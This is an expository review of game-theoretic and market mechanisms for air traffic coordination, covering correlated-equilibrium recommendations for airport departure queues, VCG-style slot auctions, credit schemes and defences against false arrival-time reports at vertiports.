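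Some cases should be small enough to solve exactly, to provide a reliable benchmark. With ten flights and five options each, there are about 9.8 million bundles, few enough for a computer to check them all. Larger cases could use the existing program's allocation procedure and the equal-weights method as baselines. Im and colleagues fixed the trading unit at 1 and the tolerance for ending a negotiation at 10 throughout. A new test should vary both, since both can distort the later rounds.

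Every simulated centre obeyed the rules. To test what happens when one does not, researchers could have it hold out for higher payments, overspend on purpose or propose its own favourite plan in every round. They should measure what that centre gains and how its behaviour affects the others, then repeat the test with several such centres at once.

The test should also disrupt the negotiation. A storm might close a route that one of the proposals uses, or a message might arrive late. A lost message could be particularly troublesome, because each centre keeps its own tally of the promised credits from what the others broadcast. If one centre missed a broadcast, the centres could disagree about who owed what.

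Finally, researchers need evidence on whether real control centres are as self-interested as the simulated ones. SMART may provide it, since local managers can decline its recommendations. If the FAA recorded which recommendations they declined and how each would have affected neighbouring airspace, researchers could estimate how much weight managers give to congestion outside their own area.

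## Recommendations that airlines have reason to follow

Voluntary recommendations can coordinate people if each recipient does best by following their own recommendation when the others follow theirs. Game theorists call a scheme of such recommendations a correlated equilibrium, a concept the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) uses the concept to advise airlines on which aircraft should leave their gates first.

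### Two drivers at an intersection

In the introductory example, two drivers approach an intersection, and each can go or stop. The table lists driver 1's cost first, then driver 2's, and a negative cost is a benefit.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 stops | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver has an even chance of getting green. A driver with a green light knows the other has a red one and will stop. Going then has a cost of −1 and stopping has a cost of 1, so the driver goes. A driver with a red light knows the other will go. Stopping then has a cost of 1 and going has a cost of 5, so the driver stops. Each driver's expected cost is 0.

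Without the light, the drivers could choose at random. If each goes with probability 1/3, neither can do better by being the only one to change strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But each has an expected cost of 1, and they crash one time in nine.

The light links the drivers' choices but doesn't change their payoffs, so it can't help when one action is best whatever the others do, as in the hold-or-release game. This limit is easy to overlook. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked people to design recommendations for rational robots. Only 37% found the best workable scheme for the prisoner's dilemma, and many gave too much weight to cooperation. Recommendations are better suited to games where players are indifferent between actions or where there are several equilibria.

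The traffic light always picks one of the game's Nash equilibria, but some schemes do better than any mixture of them. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) studies a game in which two players can each insist or yield. The table shows the points each player gets, with higher numbers being better.

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
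| Player 1 yields | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

A coin toss between the two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields gives each player 6 points on average. A coordinator can raise this average to 6⅓ points by drawing one of three outcomes with equal probability (player 1 insists, player 2 insists, or both yield) and telling each player only their own part. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, and follows because insisting gives 9 points and yielding gives 7. A player told to yield can't tell what the other will do, but also follows because yielding gives an average of 5 points and insisting gives 4.5. The advice must stay private, because a player told to yield would insist if they knew that the other was also going to yield.

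### Which aircraft leave the gate

Aircraft waste fuel and crowd the taxiways when they queue for a runway with their engines running. A virtual queue lets them wait at the gate instead. In the collaborative version, a coordinator limits how many aircraft leave the gates in each period, but airlines choose which ones. The FAA's *TFDM Surface Metering* describes a similar tool that will run when demand exceeds capacity and depends on cooperation from airlines and airports. An FAA (2025) presentation recommended explaining the tool's benefits to senior managers to win that cooperation.

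The coordinator's problem is that some choices of aircraft are much better for the airport than others. In the model by Im and colleagues, a period lasts four minutes and two runways each handle two departures per period. Flight $f$ has the cost

$$d_f = h(\ell_f + w_f) + \frac{4\,q_r}{\mu_r} + \max(0,\; m - 4)^2.$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the flight's lateness so far, and $w_f$ is 4 if it stays at the gate and 0 if it leaves. The function $h$ leaves a total of up to ten minutes unchanged and squares a longer one. The second term is the expected wait at the flight's runway, where $q_r$ is the queue after the new arrivals and $\mu_r$ is the number of departures per period. The last term is congestion on the taxiways when $m$ aircraft leave their gates together.

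Each airline minimises the weighted total for its own flights, with a weight of 1.2 for heavy aircraft, 1 for medium and 0.75 for small. The coordinator minimises the unweighted total for all flights. In the formal game, an airline may release any of its flights, so the recommendations cover how many aircraft leave and which ones.

Recommendations that airlines have reason to follow cannot resolve every conflict. Suppose an airline has one medium aircraft that is on time. Releasing it saves the airline 4 minutes at the gate but adds 2 minutes to its wait at the runway. If three other airlines' flights use the same runway, their waits rise by 6 minutes in total. As long as the taxiways are clear, the airline gains 2 minutes by releasing the aircraft whatever the others do, so it would reject advice to hold it.

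### Finding the best recommendations

Let $x$ be a joint action, which lists the flights that every airline releases, and let $z(x)$ be the probability that the coordinator recommends it. Write $J_c(x)$ for the coordinator's cost. The best scheme solves

$$\min_z \sum_x z(x)\,J_c(x)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{x_{-i}} z(x_i, x_{-i})\,\bigl[J_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - J_i(x_i', x_{-i})\bigr] \le 0$$

for every airline $i$, every recommendation $x_i$ and every alternative $x_i'$. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The inequality compares the cost of following with the cost of the alternative, averaged over what the other airlines may be doing when airline $i$ receives that recommendation.

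The probabilities enter only as weighted sums, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem with reliable solution methods. The difficulty is its size, because every aircraft can leave or stay and each extra aircraft therefore doubles the number of joint actions. There are 512 joint actions with nine aircraft and 16,384 with 14.

### When the coordinator is unsure of the airlines' costs

Airlines keep their costs private, so the coordinator has to estimate them. Let $\bar\Delta_i$ be the estimated average cost to airline $i$ of following a recommendation, minus the cost of a given alternative. The true difference is $\bar\Delta_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The chance-constrained version requires following to be in the airline's interest with probability at least $p$, the confidence level:

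$$\Pr(\bar\Delta_i + \eta_i \le 0) \ge p.$$

If the error has a normal distribution, this is the same as

$$\bar\Delta_i + \Phi^{-1}(p)\,\sigma_i \le 0.$$

The factor $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0 for $p = 0.5$, 1.28 for $p = 0.9$ and 2.33 for $p = 0.99$. Following the recommendation must therefore be better than every alternative by a safety margin that grows with the confidence level $p$ and the uncertainty. The problem is still a linear programme.

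A larger margin makes deviations less likely because only a larger error can outweigh it, but it also rules out some schemes. Every scheme that meets the condition for a high $p$ also meets it for a lower one, so raising $p$ can never improve the planned result.

The insist-or-yield game shows both effects. Suppose each player's gain from disobeying has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the best even-handed scheme for several confidence levels, and the average points if players disobey whenever the error makes disobeying worthwhile.

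| Scheme | How often both get advice to yield | Planned points per player | Actual points per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for $p = 0.5$ | 43% | 6.43 | 3.80 |
| Best for $p = 0.9$ | 21% | 6.21 | 5.71 |
| Best for $p = 0.95$ | 16% | 6.16 | 5.91 |
| $p = 0.99$ | No scheme exists | – | – |
| Coin toss between the two equilibria | 0% | 6.00 | 6.01 |

Advising both players to yield raises the planned average but gives each a stronger reason to insist. The best scheme advises both to yield as often as the condition allows, so a player told to yield disobeys with probability exactly $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$ the margin would have to be 2.33 points, but advice to insist is never worth more than 2 points.

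The coin toss has the worst planned result but the best actual one. Following it is worth 2 points to one player and 3 to the other, so they rarely disobey. The linear programme does not account for this because it optimises the planned result on the assumption that everyone follows the plan, and the confidence level only limits how often that assumption fails.

The guarantee also applies to each airline separately. If errors are independent and $p = 0.9$, the probability that six airlines all follow their recommendations could be as low as $0.9^6$, or 53%. To be 90% confident that all six will follow, a coordinator would need to set $p$ at about 0.983.

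### Combining equilibria that are already known

*Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a shortcut based on two facts. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because a coordinator can recommend it every time, and any lottery over correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. The reduced-rank method therefore finds several Nash equilibria $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(d)}$ and chooses only the probability $\theta_k$ of recommending each one.

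Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, show that this also works with uncertain costs, if each equilibrium on the list has the required safety margin. The coordinator then solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \theta_k\, J_c(x^{(k)}), \qquad \theta_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k = 1.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the equilibria's costs, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If three equilibria have costs of 100, 110 and 130, it is best to recommend the first one every time. With a linear cost, the method always has a solution of this kind, so it amounts to choosing the best equilibrium on the list, which requires neither a lottery nor secrecy. Unlike the three-outcome scheme in the insist-or-yield game, it can't improve on that equilibrium.

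Lotteries can help if the coordinator also cares about fairness. At the intersection, letting the same driver go every time gives expected costs of −1 and 1, while the traffic light gives each driver 0. The original 2024 method had an objective that penalised large differences between players' expected costs.

That paper tested the method on queues of aircraft competing for up to three runways. The full method ran out of memory beyond 512 joint actions, while the reduced one handled about two million. Where both worked, the reduced method's average delay cost was at most 0.066% higher than the full method's. It was 1.8% to 50.4% lower than in a Nash equilibrium without coordination. The size of that gap depends on which equilibrium the solver found, since it could return any of them, including a poor one.

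### Results from a simulated airport

Im and colleagues first tested the virtual queue in simulations of single periods with 6 to 14 eligible aircraft, running 100 trials for each setting. The full method exceeded the four-minute limit with nine or more aircraft, while the reduced-rank method stayed well below it even with 14. With eight or nine aircraft, the full method's delay cost was close to that of a central planner with complete control, and the reduced-rank method did slightly worse.

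The speed limit may be due more to the software than to the problem. A linear programme with 512 unknowns is small, and ordinary solvers handle far larger ones within seconds, but Im and colleagues used a solver designed for a more general class of problems. Their reduced-rank method found its equilibria by checking every joint action, which would be impractical with many more aircraft. They also equate 14 eligible aircraft with 210 an hour, over twice the departure rate at Atlanta, one of the world's busiest airports. But the hourly figure counts an aircraft again in each period it stays at its gate, and the simulated runways can handle only 60 departures an hour.

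They then simulated 16 consecutive periods, or about an hour. Accumulated delay cost was 6.0% to 8.9% lower than under first come, first served, and fell most when the coordinator knew the airlines' costs exactly. The cost measure squares long delays, so the percentage saving in minutes could be quite different. If a method found no equilibrium or ran out of time, the simulation used first come, first served for that period.

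Part of the improvement may not come from coordination. Under the first-come, first-served rule, each airline releases the flight with the earliest scheduled departure, even if another choice would suit it better. Suppose an airline can release one of two similar flights, which are 12 and 8 minutes late. Releasing the more delayed flight leaves delay costs of 144 and 144, because the other flight also reaches 12 minutes. Releasing the less delayed one leaves costs of 8 and 256, a total that is 24 lower. A self-interested airline would make this choice without advice. A comparison with airlines that independently minimise their own costs would show what the recommendations add.

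Im and colleagues also measured how often at least one of six airlines had reason to deviate. The table shows the results for $p = 0.9$.

| Method | Trials with a deviation |
|---|---|
| Full method with safety margin | Roughly 10%, more when costs are very uncertain |
| Reduced-rank method without margin | 10–20% |
| Reduced-rank method with margin | Close to 0 |

The insist-or-yield game suggests why the reduced-rank method does so well. The full method uses all the slack the condition allows, leaving some airlines with only the minimum margin. The reduced-rank method picks from a list of ready-made equilibria, whose margins are often larger than necessary. Im and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as incidental.

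The full method had many more deviations at low confidence levels. The tests went down to $p = 0.3$, where the safety margin is negative. With a standard deviation of 20, the coordinator could then recommend an action it expected to leave an airline 10.5 cost units worse off than an alternative.

Fewer deviations did not clearly reduce delays. Average delay costs were similar for all three methods in the single-period tests. In the hour-long test with very uncertain costs, the reduced-rank method without a margin sometimes had the lowest cost, because it had more equilibria to choose from. Predictability is therefore a stronger reason than efficiency for a safety margin at the airport.

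### A larger reported gain for air taxis

A companion paper, *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), reports a much stronger effect in simulations of three queues of air taxis competing for two landing sites. At intermediate confidence levels, the actual cost was 30% to 35% lower than with recommendations that ignored uncertainty. The cost rose again at very high confidence levels, as the remaining schemes became worse.

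However, the paper's formula doesn't produce this pattern. Under the formula, a queue loses 5 minutes if it gives up a landing site, nothing if it uses the site alone, and 10 minutes for each other user if it shares. The total loss is lowest with exactly one queue at each site, and a queue that disobeyed would lose at least 5 minutes. The errors have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 minutes, so an error large enough to justify disobeying would occur less than once in a thousand draws. Ordinary recommendations would almost never fail, and the best plan would be the same at every confidence level tested. The simulation presumably used different losses or errors, so a regulator should not use its results to choose $p$.

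The paper also gives a rule for deciding which costs to investigate first. The rule scores each condition in the linear programme by multiplying three numbers: the uncertainty about the airline's costs, the probability of the recommendation, and the amount by which the planned cost would fall if the condition were slightly looser. In the simulation, removing the uncertainty from the five highest-scoring conditions reduced planned cost by up to about 4.5%. The same doubt applies to that figure, but the rule's logic is sound, because better information about an airline is of little use if that airline would follow its advice anyway.

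### Why an airline might still refuse

The model assumes that airlines consider only the current period. Suppose a flight is six minutes late. Holding it for one period raises its delay cost from 6 to 10, but holding it for a second raises the cost to 196. An airline that expects the congestion to last may therefore reject advice that the model predicts it will accept.

The assumed errors also describe private costs poorly. The model adds the same error to every comparison an airline makes. If the error is large and positive, an airline would prefer to release flight B when advised to release flight A, and flight A when advised to release flight B, even if nothing else had changed. No set of costs can produce both preferences. The error is closer to a general reluctance to take advice. Real private information, such as the number of passengers with tight connections, would favour one particular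 flight. Im and colleagues leave errors that differ between alternatives to future work.

The coordinator sometimes has nothing to recommend because no equilibrium has the required margin. In the airport simulations, such failures became more common as uncertainty increased. A low deviation rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the failure rate, since airlines can't deviate from advice they never receive. Both rates may differ at a real airport, because the traffic was synthetic. The hour-long test used a single invented schedule and varied only the errors.

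Even good recommendations fail if airlines doubt that others will follow theirs. A driver with a green light should stop if the other driver is likely to ignore the red one. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that people were reluctant to follow some recommendations when playing against other people, but followed them when playing against robots that always followed theirs. Duffy and Feltovich tested 192 participants, mostly students, and found that they followed the three-outcome scheme 73% of the time and the coin toss 67% of the time. Average earnings were 5.44 points with the three-outcome scheme, 5.65 with the coin toss and 5.39 without recommendations. The difference between the two schemes was not statistically significant, but it does not support the more ambitious three-outcome scheme. Airlines meet the same competitors every day and could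 automate their responses, so they might build up more trust than strangers in a laboratory.

Airlines also have to trust the coordinator with information. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, point out that a participant may gain by staying out of a scheme or misreporting, because this can change which equilibrium the coordinator selects. An airline can have reason to follow the final advice even if it had no reason to join and report honestly. The paper's solution limits how much any one report can affect the advice to others. It works best with many participants who each have little effect on the rest, so it is less suited to an airport with five or six airlines.

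Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, note that in congestion games with a vast number of tiny participants, correlated equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. Fully rational participants then gain nothing from recommendations. Recommendations are therefore least useful in the large games where the protection against misreporting is strongest.

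Because the reduced-rank method recommends a single equilibrium, the coordinator could publish the whole plan and the alternatives it rejected. Airlines could then check that it chose the one with the lowest estimated cost, which would make the choice easier to trust. They might also notice that the same airline loses every time. In that case, the coordinator could rotate among equilibria with similar costs, or let the airlines that gain compensate the others with credits.

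## Charging for slots and guarding against false reports

A charge can persuade an airline to give up something it would rather keep, which a recommendation cannot do. In the virtual queue, an airline could gain 2 minutes by releasing an aircraft, which delayed other airlines' flights by 6 minutes. If it had to pay the equivalent of those 6 minutes, releasing the aircraft would leave it 4 minutes worse off, so it would wait. The right charge depends on what delay costs the other airlines, which only they know, so the payment rule has to give them a reason to report it honestly. Even then, an airline may still lie about when its aircraft will arrive.

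### An auction that rewards honest bids

Suppose three flights are competing for two early landing slots. A slot is worth $900 to flight A, $600 to B and $400 to C. The two highest bidders, A and B, win, and each pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Without A, flight C would have a slot worth $400, so A pays $400. B pays $400 for the same reason, and C pays nothing.

The table shows what happens if one flight changes its bid while the other two bid honestly.

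| Flight | Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, value 6 | 6 | Wins and pays 4 | 2 |
| B, value 6 | 20 | Wins and pays 4 | 2 |
| B, value 6 | 3 | Loses | 0 |
| C, value 4 | 4 | Loses | 0 |
| C, value 4 | 7 | Wins and pays 6 | −2 |

A flight's bid determines only whether it wins, and the other bids set the price. A flight that overbids can therefore pay more for a slot than the slot is worth to it, and one that underbids can miss a slot at a good price. If winners paid their own bids instead, flight A would try to bid just above 4, and if it guessed wrong, the slot could go to a flight that needs it less.

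Economists call this payment rule the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It is incentive compatible in dominant strategies, which means honesty is a bidder's best choice whatever the others do. A correlated equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on the other bidders' behaviour.

### Paying for less delay

Mehta and Vazirani (2013), in *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, extend this idea to a whole landing schedule. Airlines in their market pay the FAA to reduce the delay of particular flights. For each flight $i$, the airline lists the slots in which it could land and the cost $c_{is}$ of the delay in each slot $s$. The FAA then solves

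$$\min_x \sum_{i}\sum_{s} c_{is}\,x_{is} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s x_{is} \ge 1, \quad \sum_i x_{is} \le \mathrm{cap}(s), \quad x_{is} \ge 0,$$

where $x_{is}$ is 1 if the flight lands in that slot and $\mathrm{cap}(s)$ is the number of flights the slot can take. This linear programme always has a best solution in whole flights. It also has a companion problem, the dual, whose solution gives a price for each slot. Mehta and Vazirani adapted the method from one for calculating road tolls.

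At these prices, each flight has the slot where its price plus delay cost is lowest, and any slot with spare capacity has a price of zero. In an invented example, flights D, E and F are all due at 9:00, but only one can land every ten minutes. Ten minutes of delay costs D 5, E 3 and F 1. The schedule with the lowest total delay cost lands D first, then E, then F. The table gives each flight's price plus delay cost in every slot.

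| Flight | 9:00, price 4 | 9:10, price 1 | 9:20, free | Assigned slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 6 | 10 | 9:00 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9:10 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9:20 |

No flight would do better in another slot. Flight D pays 4 because its presence delays E and F by ten minutes each, which costs them 3 and 1 respectively.

Prices of 8 and 3 for the first two slots would support the same schedule, but D could then reduce its bill by understating its delay cost. Mehta and Vazirani prove that the lowest equilibrium prices equal the VCG payments, so at those prices each flight does best by reporting its delay cost truthfully. They also show how to find these prices quickly, by starting from any set of equilibrium prices and lowering them as far as the schedule allows. An earlier market by other researchers adjusted prices by trial and error, without a proof that the prices would settle.

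The delay costs need not rise steadily. An airline can report that the first 30 minutes hardly matter but that any further delay would disrupt its whole schedule. *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (Vazirani, 2018) describes a simpler version, first posted in 2011, that needs only the cost of a minute's delay for each flight.

To cover many airports, Mehta and Vazirani would run a separate market at each one every couple of hours, for flights already in the air, whose arrival times are fairly certain. However, a flight that did not pay would have to wait in the air, which ground delay programmes are meant to prevent.

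### Airlines with several flights

The proof of honesty treats every flight as a separate buyer, but most airlines have many flights. Suppose flights A and B in the first auction belong to the same airline. If the airline bids honestly, it wins both slots, pays 4 for each and gains 7. If it withdraws B's bid, A and C win the two slots, and the price is zero because no remaining bidder goes without a slot. The airline then gains 9, but the total value of the slots falls from 15 to 13 because C gets a slot that B valued more.

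The remedy is to charge the airline for the total loss that all its flights cause. If the airline were absent, C would gain a slot worth 4 and the other slot would stay empty. The airline therefore pays 4 for both slots together and gains 11, so it has no reason to withdraw B.

### An auction for vertiports

*Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in an auction for vertiports, the landing sites of air taxis and similar aircraft. A vertiport has separate limits on arrivals, departures and parked aircraft. Each operator submits possible routes and times for each of its aircraft, with a bid for each option. A service provider chooses the plan that maximises the value of the routes minus a penalty for crowded vertiports.

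Operator $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\rho_i}\Bigl(\max_{x'} W_{-i}(x') - W_{-i}(x)\Bigr),$$

where $x$ is the chosen plan, $W_{-i}$ is the weighted value to all other operators minus the congestion penalty, and $\rho_i$ is the weight given to operator $i$. The first term is the best result for the others if operator $i$'s own wishes counted for nothing. The operator's aircraft cannot simply be left out of this calculation, because they still take up parking places.

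Su and colleagues prove that every operator does best by bidding honestly, that an honest operator never pays more than its routes are worth to it, and that the plan maximises welfare as defined in the paper. The paper contains no experiments and leaves numerical tests to later work.

The weights are meant to stop large operators from dominating. But one suggested weight, the logarithm of the number of aircraft in an operator's fleet, would favour them, because it gives each aircraft in a large fleet more weight than an aircraft in a small one. An operator with a single aircraft would have a weight of zero.

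The proof of honesty has a more serious gap, because it covers false bids but not missing routes. Suppose operator 1 has an aircraft in the only parking place at a vertiport. Operator 1 values staying there at 15 and moving to another vertiport at 3. Operator 2 would gain 10 by landing in the occupied place. The best plan leaves the aircraft where it is, since 15 is more than 3 + 10, and operator 1 has to pay 10 for blocking operator 2. But if operator 1 leaves the move off its menu, no plan can free the parking place, so operator 1 pays nothing and its gain rises from 5 to 15. Estes and Ball found that airlines could profit from the same trick in the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program.

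The example also shows that an operator can be worse off with the auction than without it, despite the guarantee against losses. If operator 1 reports honestly, it gains 5 in the auction, which satisfies the guarantee, but it would have gained 15 by keeping its parking place without an auction.

### Who pays, and who gets the money

Richer airlines can more easily pay to avoid delays. Vazirani accepts this and compares it to paying for business class. The FAA could use the revenue to reduce landing fees for low-budget airlines, so passengers who don't mind waiting would get cheaper flights. But a bid measures what a delay costs the airline, which may be much less than what it costs the passengers.

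Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*, propose replacing money with "air-credits" that a service provider hands out. They also object that honest bids reveal sensitive business information, so their provider doesn't ask what routes are worth. It announces prices, each aircraft responds with the routes it wants, and the provider adjusts the prices.

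In a simulation of 177 drone deliveries in Toulouse, with half the capacity needed to grant every request, the scheme left 35 drones without a route. A simpler auction that also used credit budgets left 43, and one where drones maximised value minus price left 70. However, the drones received random budgets and did not belong to richer and poorer operators, so the test provides little evidence about whether credits make access fairer. It also assumed that every drone followed the procedure.

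Airlines are likely to resist charges because a ground delay programme gives them slots for free. A scheme can reduce this resistance by charging an airline only for slots beyond its existing share and paying it for any it gives up. Hoang and colleagues mention a proposed auction of this kind, which accounts for airlines' historic rights to slots and includes compensation rules. The impossibility result for credit schemes also applies to such exchanges, so they have to give up some efficiency or some protection against false bids.

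Returning the revenue to the bidders can also give them a reason to bid dishonestly. In the first auction, A and B pay a total of 8. If all three flights share this equally, C receives 2.67. By raising its bid from 4 to 5, C would increase the revenue to 10 and its own share to 3.33, although it still would not win a slot. Using the revenue to lower landing fees could have a similar effect if airlines expect to benefit from higher slot prices. To avoid this, the authority has to spend the money in a way that does not reward bidders for increasing the revenue.

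Bidders may also collude. If C agrees not to bid, A and B get their slots for nothing and save 8 between them. They could pay C 3 for this and still be better off. The slots would go to the same flights, so this collusion reduces revenue without increasing delay. A minimum price of 3 per slot would cut the saving to 2, but would leave slots unused whenever too few flights valued them at 3 or more.

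To set the payments, the provider must find the best overall plan and, for each operator, the plan that would be best for the others if that operator's wishes were ignored. This is easy for landings at a single airport but could be difficult for a network of vertiports, where the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. If the software misses one of these best plans, the payments may be wrong and operators may no longer do best by reporting honestly.

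### Credits in Europe and at San Francisco

SlotMachine, a European research project that ran from October 2020 to December 2022, came closer to practical use. Its partners included Swiss International Air Lines and EUROCONTROL. Airlines in Europe can already make simple swaps between two flights, according to *AI-powered flight allocation cuts costs and delays*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. But the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership that supported SlotMachine, says airlines' wish to keep their costs confidential has hampered swaps between different airlines.

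CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* explains that the project proposed letting airlines spend credits to give a flight priority and earn them by accepting extra delay. A genetic algorithm searched for a good order of flights, while multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, kept each airline's costs hidden from its competitors. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the project showed this to be feasible, and gives real swaps between several airlines as the next step. The demonstrator therefore provides evidence about the technology but not about how airlines would bid.

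SESAR also argues that confidentiality gives airlines an incentive to report their costs accurately. Confidentiality does remove one reason to withhold information, but an airline can still gain priority by exaggerating its costs, and confidentiality makes the exaggeration harder to spot, so the credits have to discourage it.

Kim and colleagues tested a credit auction on the arrivals published for San Francisco on 20 August 2026, with 591 flights from 52 airlines. When bad weather reduces capacity, each airline's share of the slots shrinks in proportion. The price rises until demand matches capacity, and airlines pay credits for slots beyond their share or receive credits if they take fewer.

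The scheme can make manipulation harder by dividing airlines into groups, finding a price for each group separately, and applying the lowest price to everyone. A single airline's expected gain from a false report is then at most a fixed amount multiplied by the probability that the report changes this price. Using more groups may lower that probability, but each airline has more influence in a smaller group. The bound does not apply to airlines that act together.

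The simulation included a mild capacity cut and a severe one that closed the airport for two hours. The table compares an ordinary ground delay programme with two ways of distributing the initial credits.

| | Ground delay programme | Equal credits | Credits in proportion to delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cut: total cost | $72,200 | $42,500 | $25,900 |
| Severe cut: total cost | $6.1 million | $5.0 million | $5.4 million |
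| Severe cut: cancelled flights | 30 | 51 | 34 |

Equal credits gave the lowest total cost in the severe case, but only by cancelling many more flights. Kim and colleagues set the cost of a cancellation at a $305 refund per passenger. If each passenger on a cancelled flight cost the airline about $415 more than that, for example through rebooking and stranded crews, equal credits would lose their advantage over the ground delay programme.

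The savings may also be too high because the baseline includes ration-by-schedule and compression but apparently leaves out substitution, which airlines already use to protect their most expensive flights. In the auction, by contrast, each airline gives its slots to the flights that need them most. Credits are distributed according to delay costs, which the simulation estimated from public data. If a regulator relied on airlines' own figures instead, the airlines would have a reason to inflate them before the auction began.

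### False arrival times

A schedule also depends on when aircraft can arrive. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) considers aircraft that broadcast their position and other data to a coordinator, which decides the landing order. An aircraft may report a false arrival time to improve its place, much as airlines once kept quiet about cancellations. An outsider may also send false data in an aircraft's name to cause congestion.

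In the model, an aircraft's penalty is the square of the difference between its assigned and true arrival times. The coordinator minimises the sum of these penalties, using the reported times, and keeps a minimum gap between landings. Suppose the gap is two minutes and aircraft X, Y and Z would naturally arrive ten seconds apart. The table shows what happens if Z reports an arrival time 15 seconds too early.

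| Aircraft | True arrival time | Assigned time if all are honest | Assigned time if Z reports 12:00:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12:00:00 | 11:58:10 | 11:58:05 |
| Y | 12:00:10 | 12:00:10 | 12:02:05 |
| Z | 12:00:20 | 12:02:10 | 12:00:05 |

The lie reduces Z's adjustment from 110 seconds to 15 and raises Y's from zero to 115. The total cost rises by only about 10%, so a coordinator watching the total might not notice that Z had cheated.

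An ordinary slot auction would not prevent this, because it gives bidders a reason to report honestly what a slot is worth to them but accepts their reported arrival times as true. In principle, the coordinator could extend the VCG charge to arrival times, although Im and colleagues do not propose this. The next table shows the result in squared seconds, the model's unit of cost. Without Z, X and Y would have a combined cost of 6,050, and Z pays for any increase above that.

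| Z's report | Z's own cost | Cost to X and Y | Z's charge | Z's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:20 (true) | 12,100 | 12,100 | 6,050 | 18,150 |
| 12:00:05 (false) | 225 | 26,450 | 20,400 | 20,625 |

With the charge, Z does better by reporting truthfully, but an outsider who fakes reports doesn't pay it. If an attacker made X appear 15 seconds later and Z 15 seconds earlier, the two would swap places and the total cost would rise by about 40%. Any charges would fall on the aircraft, even though they hadn't faked the reports.

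A payment also can't restore a safe distance between aircraft. If Z claims 12:00:05 but cannot land before 12:00:20, it will be only 105 seconds ahead of Y instead of the required 120. The coordinator therefore needs evidence of where aircraft really are.

Im and colleagues propose comparing each report with an independent estimate from surveillance such as radar, and rejecting any report that the estimate rules out. In the example, Z has to report a time more than ten seconds early to overtake Y. If surveillance can detect an error of eight seconds, it would catch Z, but if it is accurate only to within 15 seconds, the lie in the table could go undetected. Larger lies may also be accepted, because the estimate itself can be wrong. If it is 15 seconds too early, a report that is 30 seconds too early could still be within the permitted range.

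Some false reports will go undetected, so the coordinator also has to choose a sequencing rule that limits the harm they do. If the aircraft are self-interested, it would predict the most profitable false report under each rule and choose the rule that works best given those reports. To guard against an outside attacker, it would instead prepare for the false reports that do the most damage to the whole schedule, which could make the schedule needlessly cautious if nobody is attacking.

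The paper is an extended abstract from May 2026 with no results. Im and colleagues plan seven comparisons, with honest reports, self-interested lies and outside attacks, to measure how much delay the protection causes in normal operation and how much it prevents when reports are false. They also intend to study how to direct limited surveillance resources towards the aircraft most likely to send false data. None of the seven comparisons includes the simplest defence, which is to ignore the reports and sequence aircraft by the surveillance estimates alone. Lying would then be pointless, but the coordinator would lose accurate information that only the aircraft has, such as a planned change of speed.
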